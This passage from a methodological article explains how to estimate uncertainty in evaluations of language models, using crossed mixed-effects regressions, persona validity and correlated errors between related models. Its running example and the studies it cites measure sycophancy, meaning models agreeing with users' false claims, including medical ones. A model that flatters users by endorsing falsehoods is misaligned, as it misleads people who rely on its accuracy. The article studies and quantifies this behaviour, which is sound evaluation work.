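| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

For lists of 20 words, 48.2% of answers were correct with the original version. The usual margin of error around that figure is about 4.4 percentage points, but accuracy with the other versions ranged from 29.6% to 76.2%. Of the 15 comparisons with the original version, 14 were statistically significant. A higher share of mangoes also had inconsistent effects, lowering accuracy on lists of up to 20 words and raising it on longer ones.

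In this design the lists were a random factor, but the choice of words and the wording of the question were fixed. The usual margin of error was therefore valid only for one exact version of the task, and Ball and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the uncertainty of any broader claim. They concluded that whether GPT-4 can count had no yes-or-no answer. Their experiment used only two wordings, which can show that wording matters but give almost no information about how much scores vary across wordings in general. GPT-4 is now several generations old and its scores are only of historical interest, but testing a newer language model with a single wording would still not sample the range of possible wordings.

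### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, centres on the same distinction. It defines two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a language model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The two averages may be almost the same, but they need different error bars.

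For language model A and the retired chemistry teacher, the variance is 0.032 between items and 0.116 between repeats. The uncertainty in the average for these 40 items comes only from the repeats. If that average is used as an estimate for the wider population of false claims, the choice of items adds 0.032/40 to its variance, however many repeats there are.

| Repeats per item | Standard error for these 40 items | Standard error for all similar items |
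| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.029 |

With enough repeats, the evaluator could know the rate for these 40 items almost exactly, but the standard error in estimating the rate for similar items in general would never fall below 0.028.

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 language models' results from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the work, compares three ways to calculate a 95% interval on GPQA-Diamond. The simple-average method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The "regression-free" method also works from averages, but uses several repeats per question and a formula suited to the quantity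 being estimated. The third method is a GLMM, a mixed-effects regression suited to right-or-wrong answers.

| Quantity | Simple average | Regression-free | GLMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark accuracy | Much too wide | Valid and narrower | Not compared |
| Generalized accuracy | Valid but widest | Valid and narrower | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

The interval around the simple average is too wide for benchmark accuracy because the standard deviation includes differences in difficulty between questions, which add no uncertainty if the questions are fixed. The same interval can be correct for another claim, so an evaluator can report one that is too wide or too narrow. NIST also notes that some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model would then be reliably better on this test, but there would be no firm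 evidence that it would be better on a new one.

The narrower intervals from the GLMM depend on its extra assumptions being roughly right, though the method offers some ways to check them. It also provides information that an average does not. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 language models, and the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language models averaged about 83%. More of the variation lay between questions in "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and between repeats of the same question in "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. An evaluator interested in generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from new questions on the penguin task and from extra repeats on the logic task.

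Generalized accuracy applies to one language model at a time and generalizes only over questions. When a behavioural evaluation crosses items with personas and reports an average over several language models, its designers have to decide whether to treat each of these factors (items, personas and language models) as a sample from a wider population.

### Three standard errors for one result

The language models in the invented evaluation agreed with the user 20% of the time when they were not instructed to correct errors. If every factor is fixed, the variance of this estimate comes only from variation between repeats and is 0.116/10,000, or 0.0000116. If the items and personas are random and the language models are fixed, the variance is the full 0.002207 minus the 0.0012 due to general differences between language models, which leaves 0.001007. This still includes the variance from combinations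 of language model with item and with persona, because new items and personas would combine differently with these five language models.

| Random factors | Standard error | 95% interval | Claim that the interval supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.003 | 19.3% to 20.7% | These five language models agree with these 40 claims, from these 10 personas, about 20% of the time. |
| Items and personas | 0.032 | 13.8% to 26.2% | These five language models agree about 20% of the time, on average, with false claims and users like the ones tested. |
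| Items, personas and language models | 0.047 | 10.8% to 29.2% | Language models like these agree about 20% of the time, on average, with false claims and users like the ones tested. |

The naive standard error of 0.004 is slightly too large for the narrowest of these claims and far too small for the others.

The narrow interval is suitable for testing whether an update changed a language model's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. Suppose a developer updates language model A and runs the same 400 prompts again, with five repeats each. With items and personas fixed, the standard error of the change is √(2 × 0.116/2,000), or 0.011, so the developer can detect a shift of about 2 percentage points. A claim that the update made the language model more sycophantic with users in general needs a wider interval.

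A company that has to choose a language model for its customers would usually want items and personas to be random and the language model to be fixed. The 0.032 in the table is for the average of all five, though, and an average over five language models is less uncertain than the rate for any one of them. For language model A alone, the standard error is:

√(0.020/40 + 0.004/10 + 0.010/40 + 0.002/400 + 0.002/10 + 0.116/2,000) = 0.038

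A headline such as "AI agrees with one false claim in five" requires the widest interval in the table. It also requires that the five language models resemble a sample from some wider population, an assumption that the interval calculation depends on but cannot test.

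## Can a few related models and invented personas represent a population?

The interval from 10.8% to 29.2% treats the five language models and the ten personas as samples, although the evaluator drew neither at random. Random draws are not strictly necessary, but the levels of a random factor must be exchangeable, meaning that the analyst's expectations would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels. An analyst who knows language models A to E only by their letters has no reason to think that A resembles B more than it resembles E. Learning that A and B come from the same developer gives the analyst a reason, and exchangeability then fails.

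Levels can be related and still be exchangeable, but every pair must be equally alike. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) illustrates this with questions about reading passages. A random intercept for each passage gives every pair of questions about it the same covariance, even if some pairs are near-copies and others have little in common. A claim about new levels also requires the untested levels to be exchangeable with the tested ones.

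Repeats meet this condition almost by construction, as long as the provider doesn't update the language model during the run. Items usually come close. If 12 of the 40 false claims concern medicine and the rest geography, the medical claims may resemble each other, but the analyst can add subject to the regression so that items only have to be exchangeable within each subject. The condition is harder to meet for language models and personas.

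### How alike language models are

Language models learn from much of the same web text, and developers train newer ones partly on the output of older ones, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Distillation deliberately trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Many open models are derived directly from others. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 leaderboard entries and warned that many were modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Such ancestry can be visible in the text that models produce, and *PhyloLM* (2024) used that text to reconstruct the known family tree of five Mistral models.

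In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' errors were on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Language models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
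| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Language models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On HuggingFace, with other features held constant, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

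Picking one language model per developer therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured similarity more directly by testing how well two language models' responses compress together, which reveals shared structure in the text. Among 38 language models, pairs with less shared structure also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for similarity of meaning and for capability. An evaluator could use a measure like this, instead of company names, to choose less similar language models.

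These studies all measured knowledge and reasoning, and none measured sycophancy. Sycophancy may vary more by developer, because it depends partly on the training each developer adds after pretraining on web text.

### The effective number of language models

Studies of language models as judges convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. They use the formula for the effective sample size, with the average correlation between the judges' errors in place of the intraclass correlation.

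In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items asking whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine judges who erred independently. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of language model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them.

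The effective number also depends on what is being measured. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that the same 32 judges were worth about two independent votes when only right and wrong answers were counted. When they compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread of human answers, the judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task.

Judges' errors are correlated because different judges fail on the same items. In a crossed evaluation the item component already covers this, so it would be a mistake to count the five language models in the invented evaluation as two. However, related language models may have similar overall rates of agreement with users, and the formula for the variance of the mean does not account for that.

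Suppose that A, B and C come from one developer, and D and E from two others. Suppose also that 0.004 of the language-model component of 0.006 lies between developers and 0.002 between language models from the same developer. The first developer contributes three-fifths of the average and the others one-fifth each, so the contribution to the variance of the mean is:

0.004 × (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) + 0.002/5 = 0.00216

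The language models contribute 0.00216 to the variance of the overall rate, compared with 0.0012 for five unrelated models. Dividing the between-model variance of 0.006 by 0.00216 gives an effective number of about 2.8 language models. The standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.047 to 0.056. Giving each developer equal weight would raise the effective number to 3.2, but the result would then be an average over developers.

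### What an evaluator can do about it

The calculation above treats the developer as a grouping level, with language models nested in developers. Researchers who compare cultures or languages face the same difficulty, because societies with a common history are not independent cases. This is known as Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), researchers in several fields first tried to select unrelated or balanced samples. A regression can instead include a component for each language family and another for each language, as in *Computational Typology* (2025). The same approach would work for language models if an evaluation covered many developers, but three developers provide almost no information about how much developers differ in general.

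The evaluator can also treat the language models as fixed. The conclusion then concerns only those five, so the fact that some are related doesn't affect the error bar. An average can still hide large differences between them, so the evaluator should also report a separate rate for each language model. For example, an average of 20% could come from rates of 8%, 11%, 14%, 19% and 48%.

Readers are likely to compare results reported separately for each language model, and five models make ten pairs. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models and found that testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. In real data from six language models on 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards.

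### Inference from a handful of language models

The language-model component of 0.006 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.7 percentage points. If an evaluator estimated this standard deviation from five unrelated language models, with normally distributed rates and no other source of error, the 95% interval would run from 4.6 to 22 points. With 20 language models, it would run from 5.9 to 11.3 points.

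Lin therefore advises treating results from fewer than about five independent language models as essentially descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested. For stable variance estimates, Lin suggests 20 or more. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* also sets the minimum at five levels. With fewer, the estimated variance may be zero, and the regression then treats the levels as if they did not differ. Five is not a sharp boundary, and small-sample corrections cannot make up for missing language models. The invented evaluation has five language models, but if three share a developer, it falls short of Lin's minimum for independent models.

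Having few levels affects some other estimates less. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, simulated ecological data with few levels and found little influence on the estimates of fixed effects or their uncertainty, at least in the simple cases tested. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated its six language models as fixed in the main analysis and gave each a random intercept in a second. The effect of the memory condition on one type of error remained large in the second analysis, but the estimate of the variance between language models was very imprecise. The second analysis also allowed only the overall error rate to vary between language models, not the effect of the condition. An evaluator who expects an instruction to work on new language models needs to know how much its effect varies between them, and six language models give little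 information about that.

### Fixed or random?

One reason to treat language models as fixed is that evaluators pick particular systems because they are widely used or newly released, and readers want to know about those specific systems. Mandujano Reyes accordingly treats language models as fixed and questions as random. Another reason is that the wider population is hard to define. It could include every language model ever released or only those in use today, and it could count each one equally or in proportion to its users.

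People who treat language models as a random factor can reply that an evaluation's conclusion often concerns the next model, because developers may have replaced the tested ones by the time the evaluation is published. Choosing the models deliberately does not settle whether they should be treated as random, because the evaluator also wrote the 40 false claims deliberately, and almost everyone would treat those as random.

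This reply is right about deliberate choice, but the next language model is unlikely to be exchangeable with these five. It will be newer than all of them and may have been trained on their output or given extra training against sycophancy. The wide interval at best describes another language model of the same generation. If all current systems share a tendency because of their common training data, that tendency is part of the average and adds nothing to the estimated variance between them. The interval therefore doesn't account for the chance that a new training method will remove it.

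Some claims can be proved with a single language model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* distinguishes claims that some language model can do a thing from claims about all language models. If one model keeps endorsing false claims after being instructed to correct errors, that is enough to prove the instruction can fail. The paper suggests that general claims may have to rest on reasoning about how language models work, rather than on testing a few.

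For the invented evaluation, the best choice is to treat the language models as fixed in the main analysis and report all five rates. The evaluator can add an analysis that treats them as random to show how much wider the uncertainty might be. The two analyses can give quite different results. In Kishore's study of ratings, fixing the language models raised the reliability from .93 to .98, but the higher figure applies only to the narrower claim about those particular models.

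### Where personas come from

Ten personas written by the evaluator are at best exchangeable with others the same evaluator might have written. They are useful for testing a specific idea, such as whether language models defer more to experts than to beginners, but they do not represent users, because nobody knows how common a "nervous first-year student" is among real users or which kinds of user the evaluator forgot.

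Generating more personas with a language model doesn't make them representative. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as language models wrote more of each persona. One simulation using generated personas predicted a Democratic sweep in the 2024 US presidential election, which the Republican candidate won. Generated descriptions can also be lower in quality. In a study of Bangladesh, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), people rated human personas above generated ones in every category.

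Personas sampled from data about real people give a better basis for treating persona as a random factor. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) built 8.3 billion persona records in *MatrAIx*. They sampled some from population statistics, with rules that keep related attributes, such as first language and English proficiency, consistent. Others came from sources such as biographies, product reviews and surveys. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) starts from social media data and selects personas so that their answers match human distributions, such as those of personality traits.

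Both methods still depend on the population behind the data. A perfect sample of the world's adults would not represent chatbot users, who may be younger and may ask about different things. Usage records would suit a behavioural evaluation better, provided that users consent and the evaluator removes identifying details. Heavy users appear in more conversations, so the evaluator must also decide whether the rate should describe the average user or the average conversation.

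### Descriptions of users and roles for language models

The personas in the invented evaluation describe the user, whereas Shah and colleagues had the language models play the personas. Some evaluations combine the two by having one language model play a user who talks to another model.

These arrangements need different checks. If the persona describes the user, the evaluator needs to check whether the language model would respond the same way to a real user of that kind. A real retired chemistry teacher might never mention the job and reveal it only through vocabulary or a confident tone. If a language model plays the person, the evaluator needs to check whether it behaves as such a person would. Most studies of persona fidelity address the second question, so they apply directly to simulated users but only indirectly to a one-line description in a prompt.

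Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, find that language models reproduce some differences between groups much better than differences between individuals. They gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had completed a workplace survey. Changing a profile's job role between managerial and non-managerial shifted the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education shifted them by 0.33, compared with a difference of 0.44 among people. A simple classifier could still almost always tell the simulated answers from the human ones.

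*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict how a person's answer differs from the average answer to the same question. In four datasets, the predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variance in these differences. Random inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall, because 61% of the variance persisted when people answered the same questions again about four weeks later. Most of that stable variance was specific to individual questions, such as a person's liking for jazz or dislike of cilantro, and the language model recovered about a tenth of it.

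More detailed personas helped only a little. In one dataset, the predictions explained 0.1% of the variance with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. The simulated answers also varied less than human ones in three of the four datasets, where their standard deviation was typically 49% to 63% of the human figure.

This narrowing could make an evaluation look too precise. Suppose the ten personas in the invented evaluation show only 60% of the standard deviation that real users would. The persona component should then be about 0.011 instead of 0.004, and the standard error of the overall rate would rise from 0.047 to 0.054. Nobody has shown that descriptions of users are narrowed this much, but a small persona component is not evidence that real users get similar treatment.

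Simulated people can also show effects that real people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison covering 156 published studies. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Hullman and colleagues consider unadjusted simulations useful for exploration, but recommend combining them with human data when a study has to confirm a result.

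### Do different language models play a persona alike?

The answer depends on how different the personas are. *Stable Personas* (2026) asked language models to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. The choice of language model explained only 0.3% of the variance in self-reported symptoms and 2.6% in observers' ratings. The personas were designed to differ widely in their symptoms, which leaves a small share of the variance for everything else. Average scores still differed between language models. For the moderate persona, the average self-reported score was 15.7 with Claude and 22.1 with GPT OSS.

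When personas are less extreme, the language model can affect behaviour more than the persona does. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) rotated the same personas among different language models in a simulated social network. In networks with four language models, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variance in comments per post, while the persona explained 5.6%. A classifier could identify the language model from its vocabulary 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time.

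The way a persona is written can also change which language model looks best. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), personas that included a scenario raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points compared with demographic descriptions, but lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6. For simulated users, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) found that several persona effects had the same direction across three recent language models, though in one task the effect depended on which model simulated the user.

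If a separate language model plays the user, it is another factor in the design. The evaluator should use the same user model with all five tested models, because otherwise a difference between A and B might come from their simulated users. Ideally, the evaluator would also repeat part of the evaluation with a different user model. In the invented evaluation, the persona is only a description, and differences in how the tested models react to the same persona are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The ten hand-written personas support conclusions only about those ten descriptions. To draw conclusions about users in general, the evaluator would need to sample profiles from real users and compare the results with some real conversations, to check that the descriptions have the same effect as the people.

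## How does a mixed-effects regression separate the sources of variation?

The standard errors for the invented evaluation have so far relied on made-up variance components. A real evaluator has to estimate those components from the responses, usually with a mixed-effects regression. This regression combines fixed effects, such as the effect of the instruction to correct errors, with random effects for items, personas and language models.

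### Building the equation

Each response is 0 or 1, so the regression describes the probability p of agreement. It uses the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), because a sum of effects can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, −2 to 12% and −3 to 5%.

Suppose the instruction halves the average rate of agreement, from 20% to 10%. The simplest regression contains only the condition:

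logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ × instruction

"Instruction" is 0 when the instruction is absent and 1 when present. β₀ is the logit without the instruction, here −1.4, and β₁ is the change the instruction produces, here −0.8. These coefficients reproduce the two averages, but the regression treats all 20,000 responses as independent, so its standard errors are as misleading as the naive ones.

The next step adds a random intercept for each item, persona and language model:

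logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ × instruction + item + persona + language model

Each of the 40 items has its own item term, a number that is positive for claims that language models accept unusually often. The regression assumes that these 40 numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and it estimates the variance of that distribution. It treats the ten personas and the five language models the same way.

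This version still assumes that a claim that is unusually convincing to language model A is equally so to the other four. Interactions remove that assumption:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ × instruction + item + persona + language model + (item × language model) + (item × persona) + (persona × language model)

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical software R, the same regression is:

```
glmer(agrees ~ instruction + (1 | item) + (1 | persona) + (1 | llm)
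      + (1 | item:llm) + (1 | item:persona) + (1 | persona:llm),
      family = binomial)
```

The tilde means "depends on". In `(1 | item)`, the 1 stands for an intercept and the bar means "grouped by", so the term gives each item its own intercept. The colon in `item:llm` creates one group for each of the 200 combinations of item and language model. The last line specifies that the outcome has two possible values.

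Here are some invented results, with β₀ = −2.0 and β₁ = −1.0. Both differ from the earlier values because they describe one fixed combination of item, persona and language model rather than the average over all combinations. The last column shows the rate of agreement without the instruction when one term is a standard deviation below or above zero and the others are zero.

| Term | What it captures | Variance | Rate one standard deviation below and above |
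| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Some claims are more convincing to every language model | 1.20 | 4% and 29% |
| Persona | Some users get more agreement from every language model | 0.25 | 8% and 18% |
| Language model | Some language models agree more in general | 0.35 | 7% and 20% |
| Item × language model | A language model is unusually prone to accept a particular claim | 0.60 | 6% and 23% |
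| Item × persona | A claim is more convincing from a particular user | 0.10 | 9% and 16% |
| Persona × language model | A language model defers unusually often to a particular user | 0.10 | 9% and 16% |

The regression predicts a response by adding the relevant terms. Suppose that the Sydney claim has an effect of +0.6, the retired chemistry teacher +0.2 and language model A +0.9. A's interaction with the Sydney claim adds 0.5 and its interaction with the teacher adds 0.1, while the item × persona interaction is zero. Adding these terms to the intercept of −2.0 gives a logit of 0.3, which is a probability of 57%. The instruction lowers the logit to −0.7 and the probability to 33%.

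The equation has no term for repeats because a probability of 57% already implies how much repeats will vary. On the logit scale, statisticians assign this variation a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which measures sycophancy in models that process images as well as text, uses this convention. Its estimated item variance is 2.745, so the items' share is 2.745/(2.745 + 3.29), or 45%. In the invented results, the items' share is 1.20/(2.60 + 3.29), or 20%. Mandujano Reyes points out that a share on the logit scale is larger than the intraclass correlation of the 0-or-1 scores, which would be about 11% in the invented results.

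An evaluator who treats the language models as fixed moves them out of the random part:

```
agrees ~ instruction * llm + (1 | item) + (1 | persona)
         + (1 | item:llm) + (1 | item:persona) + (1 | persona:llm)
```

The asterisk gives each language model its own rate and its own effect of the instruction. Both versions still assume that the instruction shifts the logit equally for every item and persona. Adding random slopes would relax this assumption.

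### Crossed random effects in psycholinguistics

Psycholinguists adopted this approach largely because of *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008). Textbooks of the time focused on nested factors, such as pupils within schools, and most language researchers still averaged their data over participants or words before running statistical tests. Bates had developed the lme4 function that fits models with crossed factors directly to individual responses.

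In Baayen and colleagues' introductory example, three people each respond to three words under two timing conditions, which gives 18 reaction times. The first person took 466 milliseconds to respond to the first word in the slower condition. Baayen and colleagues split this time into an average of 522.2 for that condition, minus 28.3 because the word is easy, minus 26.2 because the person is fast, and minus 2.0 for random noise. An analyst sees only the 466, but the regression can estimate the parts because the same person also responds to other words and other people respond to the same word.

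That example has a continuous outcome. A companion article in the same journal, *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), extended the approach to binary outcomes. Researchers have since applied crossed regressions to language models. *DEPART* (2026), for example, cites Baayen and colleagues for its analysis of language models crossed with benchmarks and human languages. The GLMM in NIST's AI 800-3 belongs to the same family of models.

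### Partial pooling

Random intercepts for 1,000 people and 10,000 words could count as two extra parameters (the variances) or as 11,000 (the individual effects). Baayen and colleagues reject both counts. The individual effects cannot vary freely, because the regression pulls each one towards zero, more strongly when the effect is estimated from less data. This is called shrinkage or partial pooling.

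Suppose an evaluator wants to know which false claims language model A accepts from the retired chemistry teacher. It accepts one claim in five repeats out of five, while its average over all 40 claims is 20%. The evaluator could ignore the differences between items and estimate 20% for this claim too (complete pooling), or ignore the other items and estimate 100% (no pooling). Partial pooling is a compromise:

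estimate = w × the item's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = variance between items / (variance between items + sampling variance of the item's own rate)

*PEBS* (2026) uses this formula to adjust for differences between the people who rate language models' responses, and notes that it gives the same estimates as a linear mixed-effects regression. For language model A and the teacher, the variance is 0.032 between items and 0.116 between repeats. With five repeats, the sampling variance is 0.116/5 = 0.0232, so w = 0.032/(0.032 + 0.0232) = 0.58. The estimate for the claim is 0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 20%, or 66%.

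| Repeats | Weight on the item's own rate | Estimate if A always agreed | Estimate if A never agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.22 | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 66% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 95% | 1% |

A GLMM does something similar on the logit scale, though without such a simple formula. Pooling is especially useful there because an item with no agreement has a raw logit of minus infinity.

Partial pooling makes a list of the worst items more reliable. With only five repeats, some of the claims at the top of a raw ranking are there by luck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes ending an evaluation once its results are precise enough, also favours partial pooling because it keeps estimates stable when some items have far fewer responses than others. However, partial pooling understates how extreme the truly exceptional items are. If language model A would always accept a dangerous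 claim, a pooled estimate of 66% understates the risk. An evaluator who finds such a claim should collect more repeats on it rather than rely on the pooled estimate.

### What the variance components show

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation much like the invented one, but with false medical claims. It crossed 500 questions, five language models and 48 combinations of user role, supporting evidence and other features. Each question was run ten times for every model and combination of features, giving 1.2 million responses. The regressions have fixed effects for the features and random intercepts for questions and language models.

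When the false claim appeared in the user's first message, the standard deviation on the logit scale was 4.21 between questions and 1.16 between language models. The odds of sycophancy were therefore 67 times as high for a question one standard deviation above average as for an average question, and 3.2 times as high for a language model one standard deviation above average as for an average model. When the user challenged an answer the language model had given, these ratios were 16 for questions and 5.6 for language models.

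Ping and colleagues conclude that the selection of questions is central to such evaluations. This holds when comparing results across benchmarks, since two sets of questions could give very different rates. For a claim about language models in general, the number of questions and language models also matters. On the logit scale, the 500 questions contribute 4.21²/500, or 0.035, to the variance of the average, and the five language models contribute 1.16²/5, or 0.27, which is almost eight times as much.

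Item effects can also suggest why some claims elicit more sycophancy than others. Ping and colleagues sorted their questions into five categories and found a sycophancy rate of 16.6% for the 45 questions on epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for the other categories. An evaluator can add such a category to the regression as a fixed effect, and the item variance then measures only the differences that the category does not explain. Ping and colleagues' regressions have no question × language model term, so they can't show whether different language models are sycophantic about different claims.

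*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports much smaller variance components. It tests whether a language model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. Twelve language models judged 63 items in 84,088 calls, deciding, for example, whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each of the 8,387 scores in the analysis is the difference between how often a language model gave a particular answer after a series of earlier judgments and how often it gave that answer in a fresh conversation. On average, the earlier judgments raised the probability of "no" by about five percentage points.

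A linear mixed-effects regression attributed 2.6% of the variance in these scores to language models and 6.6% to items. These shares are small partly because subtracting the fresh-conversation rate cancels the general level of each item and language model, leaving only differences in the effect of the history. The remaining 91% includes any item × language model interaction as well as noise, because the regression had no term for that interaction.

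Temkit used the item share of the variance to calculate an effective sample size of about 870. Each item has about 133 scores, so the design effect is 1 + 132 × 0.066, or 9.7. This effective sample size is suitable for conclusions about those 12 language models. For conclusions about language models in general, the calculation must also include the language-model share. That share is smaller, but each language model has about 700 scores, so it adds roughly 698 × 0.026, or 18, to the design effect and reduces the effective sample size to about 300.

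### What happens when a term is missing

Leaving out a random effect often makes standard errors too small, but it can also make them too large. In the comparison of six language models by Mandujano Reyes, the 1,497 shared questions came from 14 subjects. The first regression had a random intercept for subject only, and gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two language models. That was about the same as if the models had answered separate sets of questions. The correct version adds an intercept for each question within its subject:

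```
score ~ model + (1 | subject) + (1 | subject:question)
```

The standard error fell to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. Without the question term, differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject count as noise instead of cancelling out. The same would happen in the invented evaluation if the evaluator grouped the false claims by topic but left out the intercept for individual items.

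Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, used a larger set of crossed terms to study how mathematical ability carries over between languages. They took 100 templates for school-level problems from an existing English benchmark, prepared matching versions in 15 languages, including English, and generated 20 problems from each version. They then fitted a logistic regression to results from 46 versions of 35 open models from nine families, which gave 69,000 combinations of language model, language and template. The fixed effects include a language model's size and the amount of web text in a language.

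| Random effect | Standard deviation on the logit scale |
| --- | --- |
| Family of language models | 1.31 |
| Template | 1.21 |
| Base model within a family | 0.73 |
| Language model × language | 0.58 |
| Language | 0.25 |

The family term accounts for similarities between related language models. About three-quarters of the variance between base models that size and other features did not explain was between families (1.31², compared with 0.73² within families), though this estimate is rough because there were only nine families.

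The variance components also indicate how well the results will generalise to new cases. Features of the languages explained 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance in the language model × language term. Enevoldsen and colleagues could therefore predict the average score in a left-out language to within 3.2 percentage points, but an individual language model's score there only to within 6.0. Testing the language models on ten templates in the new language reduced the error for individual models to 4.2 points.

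Their main regression assumes that a template is equally hard in every language. When they added a template × language term, its standard deviation was 0.92, larger than that of the language model × language term. The fit improved greatly, standard errors grew by about 5%, and the significant effects stayed significant. They kept the original regression as their main analysis to avoid choosing a specification after seeing the results, and recommended the extra term for future work.

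In a word-recognition experiment described by Baayen and colleagues, seeing the same word about 40 trials earlier at first appeared to slow people down (t = 2.13). After the analysts added predictors such as the person's reaction time on the previous trial and removed outliers, it appeared to speed them up (t = −2.64). The later analysis may well be the better one, since reaction times depend on recent trials. But when the direction of an effect depends on such modelling choices, readers need to know which of them the analysts made in advance.

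### The Bayesian version

The lme4 package bases its standard errors on a single best estimate of each variance, even when that estimate is highly uncertain, as it is with five language models. A Bayesian regression uses the same equation but carries the uncertainty about the variances through to the other results. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a prior distribution, which describes its plausible values before the data are considered, and the software combines this prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution.

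*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting these regressions. It is designed for capability tests, but the regressions suit behavioural evaluations too. The overall logit typically has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of its weight on rates between 12% and 88%. Standard deviations between groups have a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution), often with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of its weight below 0.2.

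An evaluator should check that these priors suit the evaluation before using them. Ping and colleagues found a sycophancy rate of 2.5% when the false claim came in the first message, far outside the first range, and a standard deviation of 4.21 between questions, far outside the second. The priors fit poorly even in the first example in *HiBayES*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions, a gap of 1.8 on the logit scale. There were enough data to outweigh the prior, but with ten questions of each kind the prior would have pulled the two estimates much closer together. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a prior predictive check, which simulates results from the priors alone to show whether those results look reasonable.

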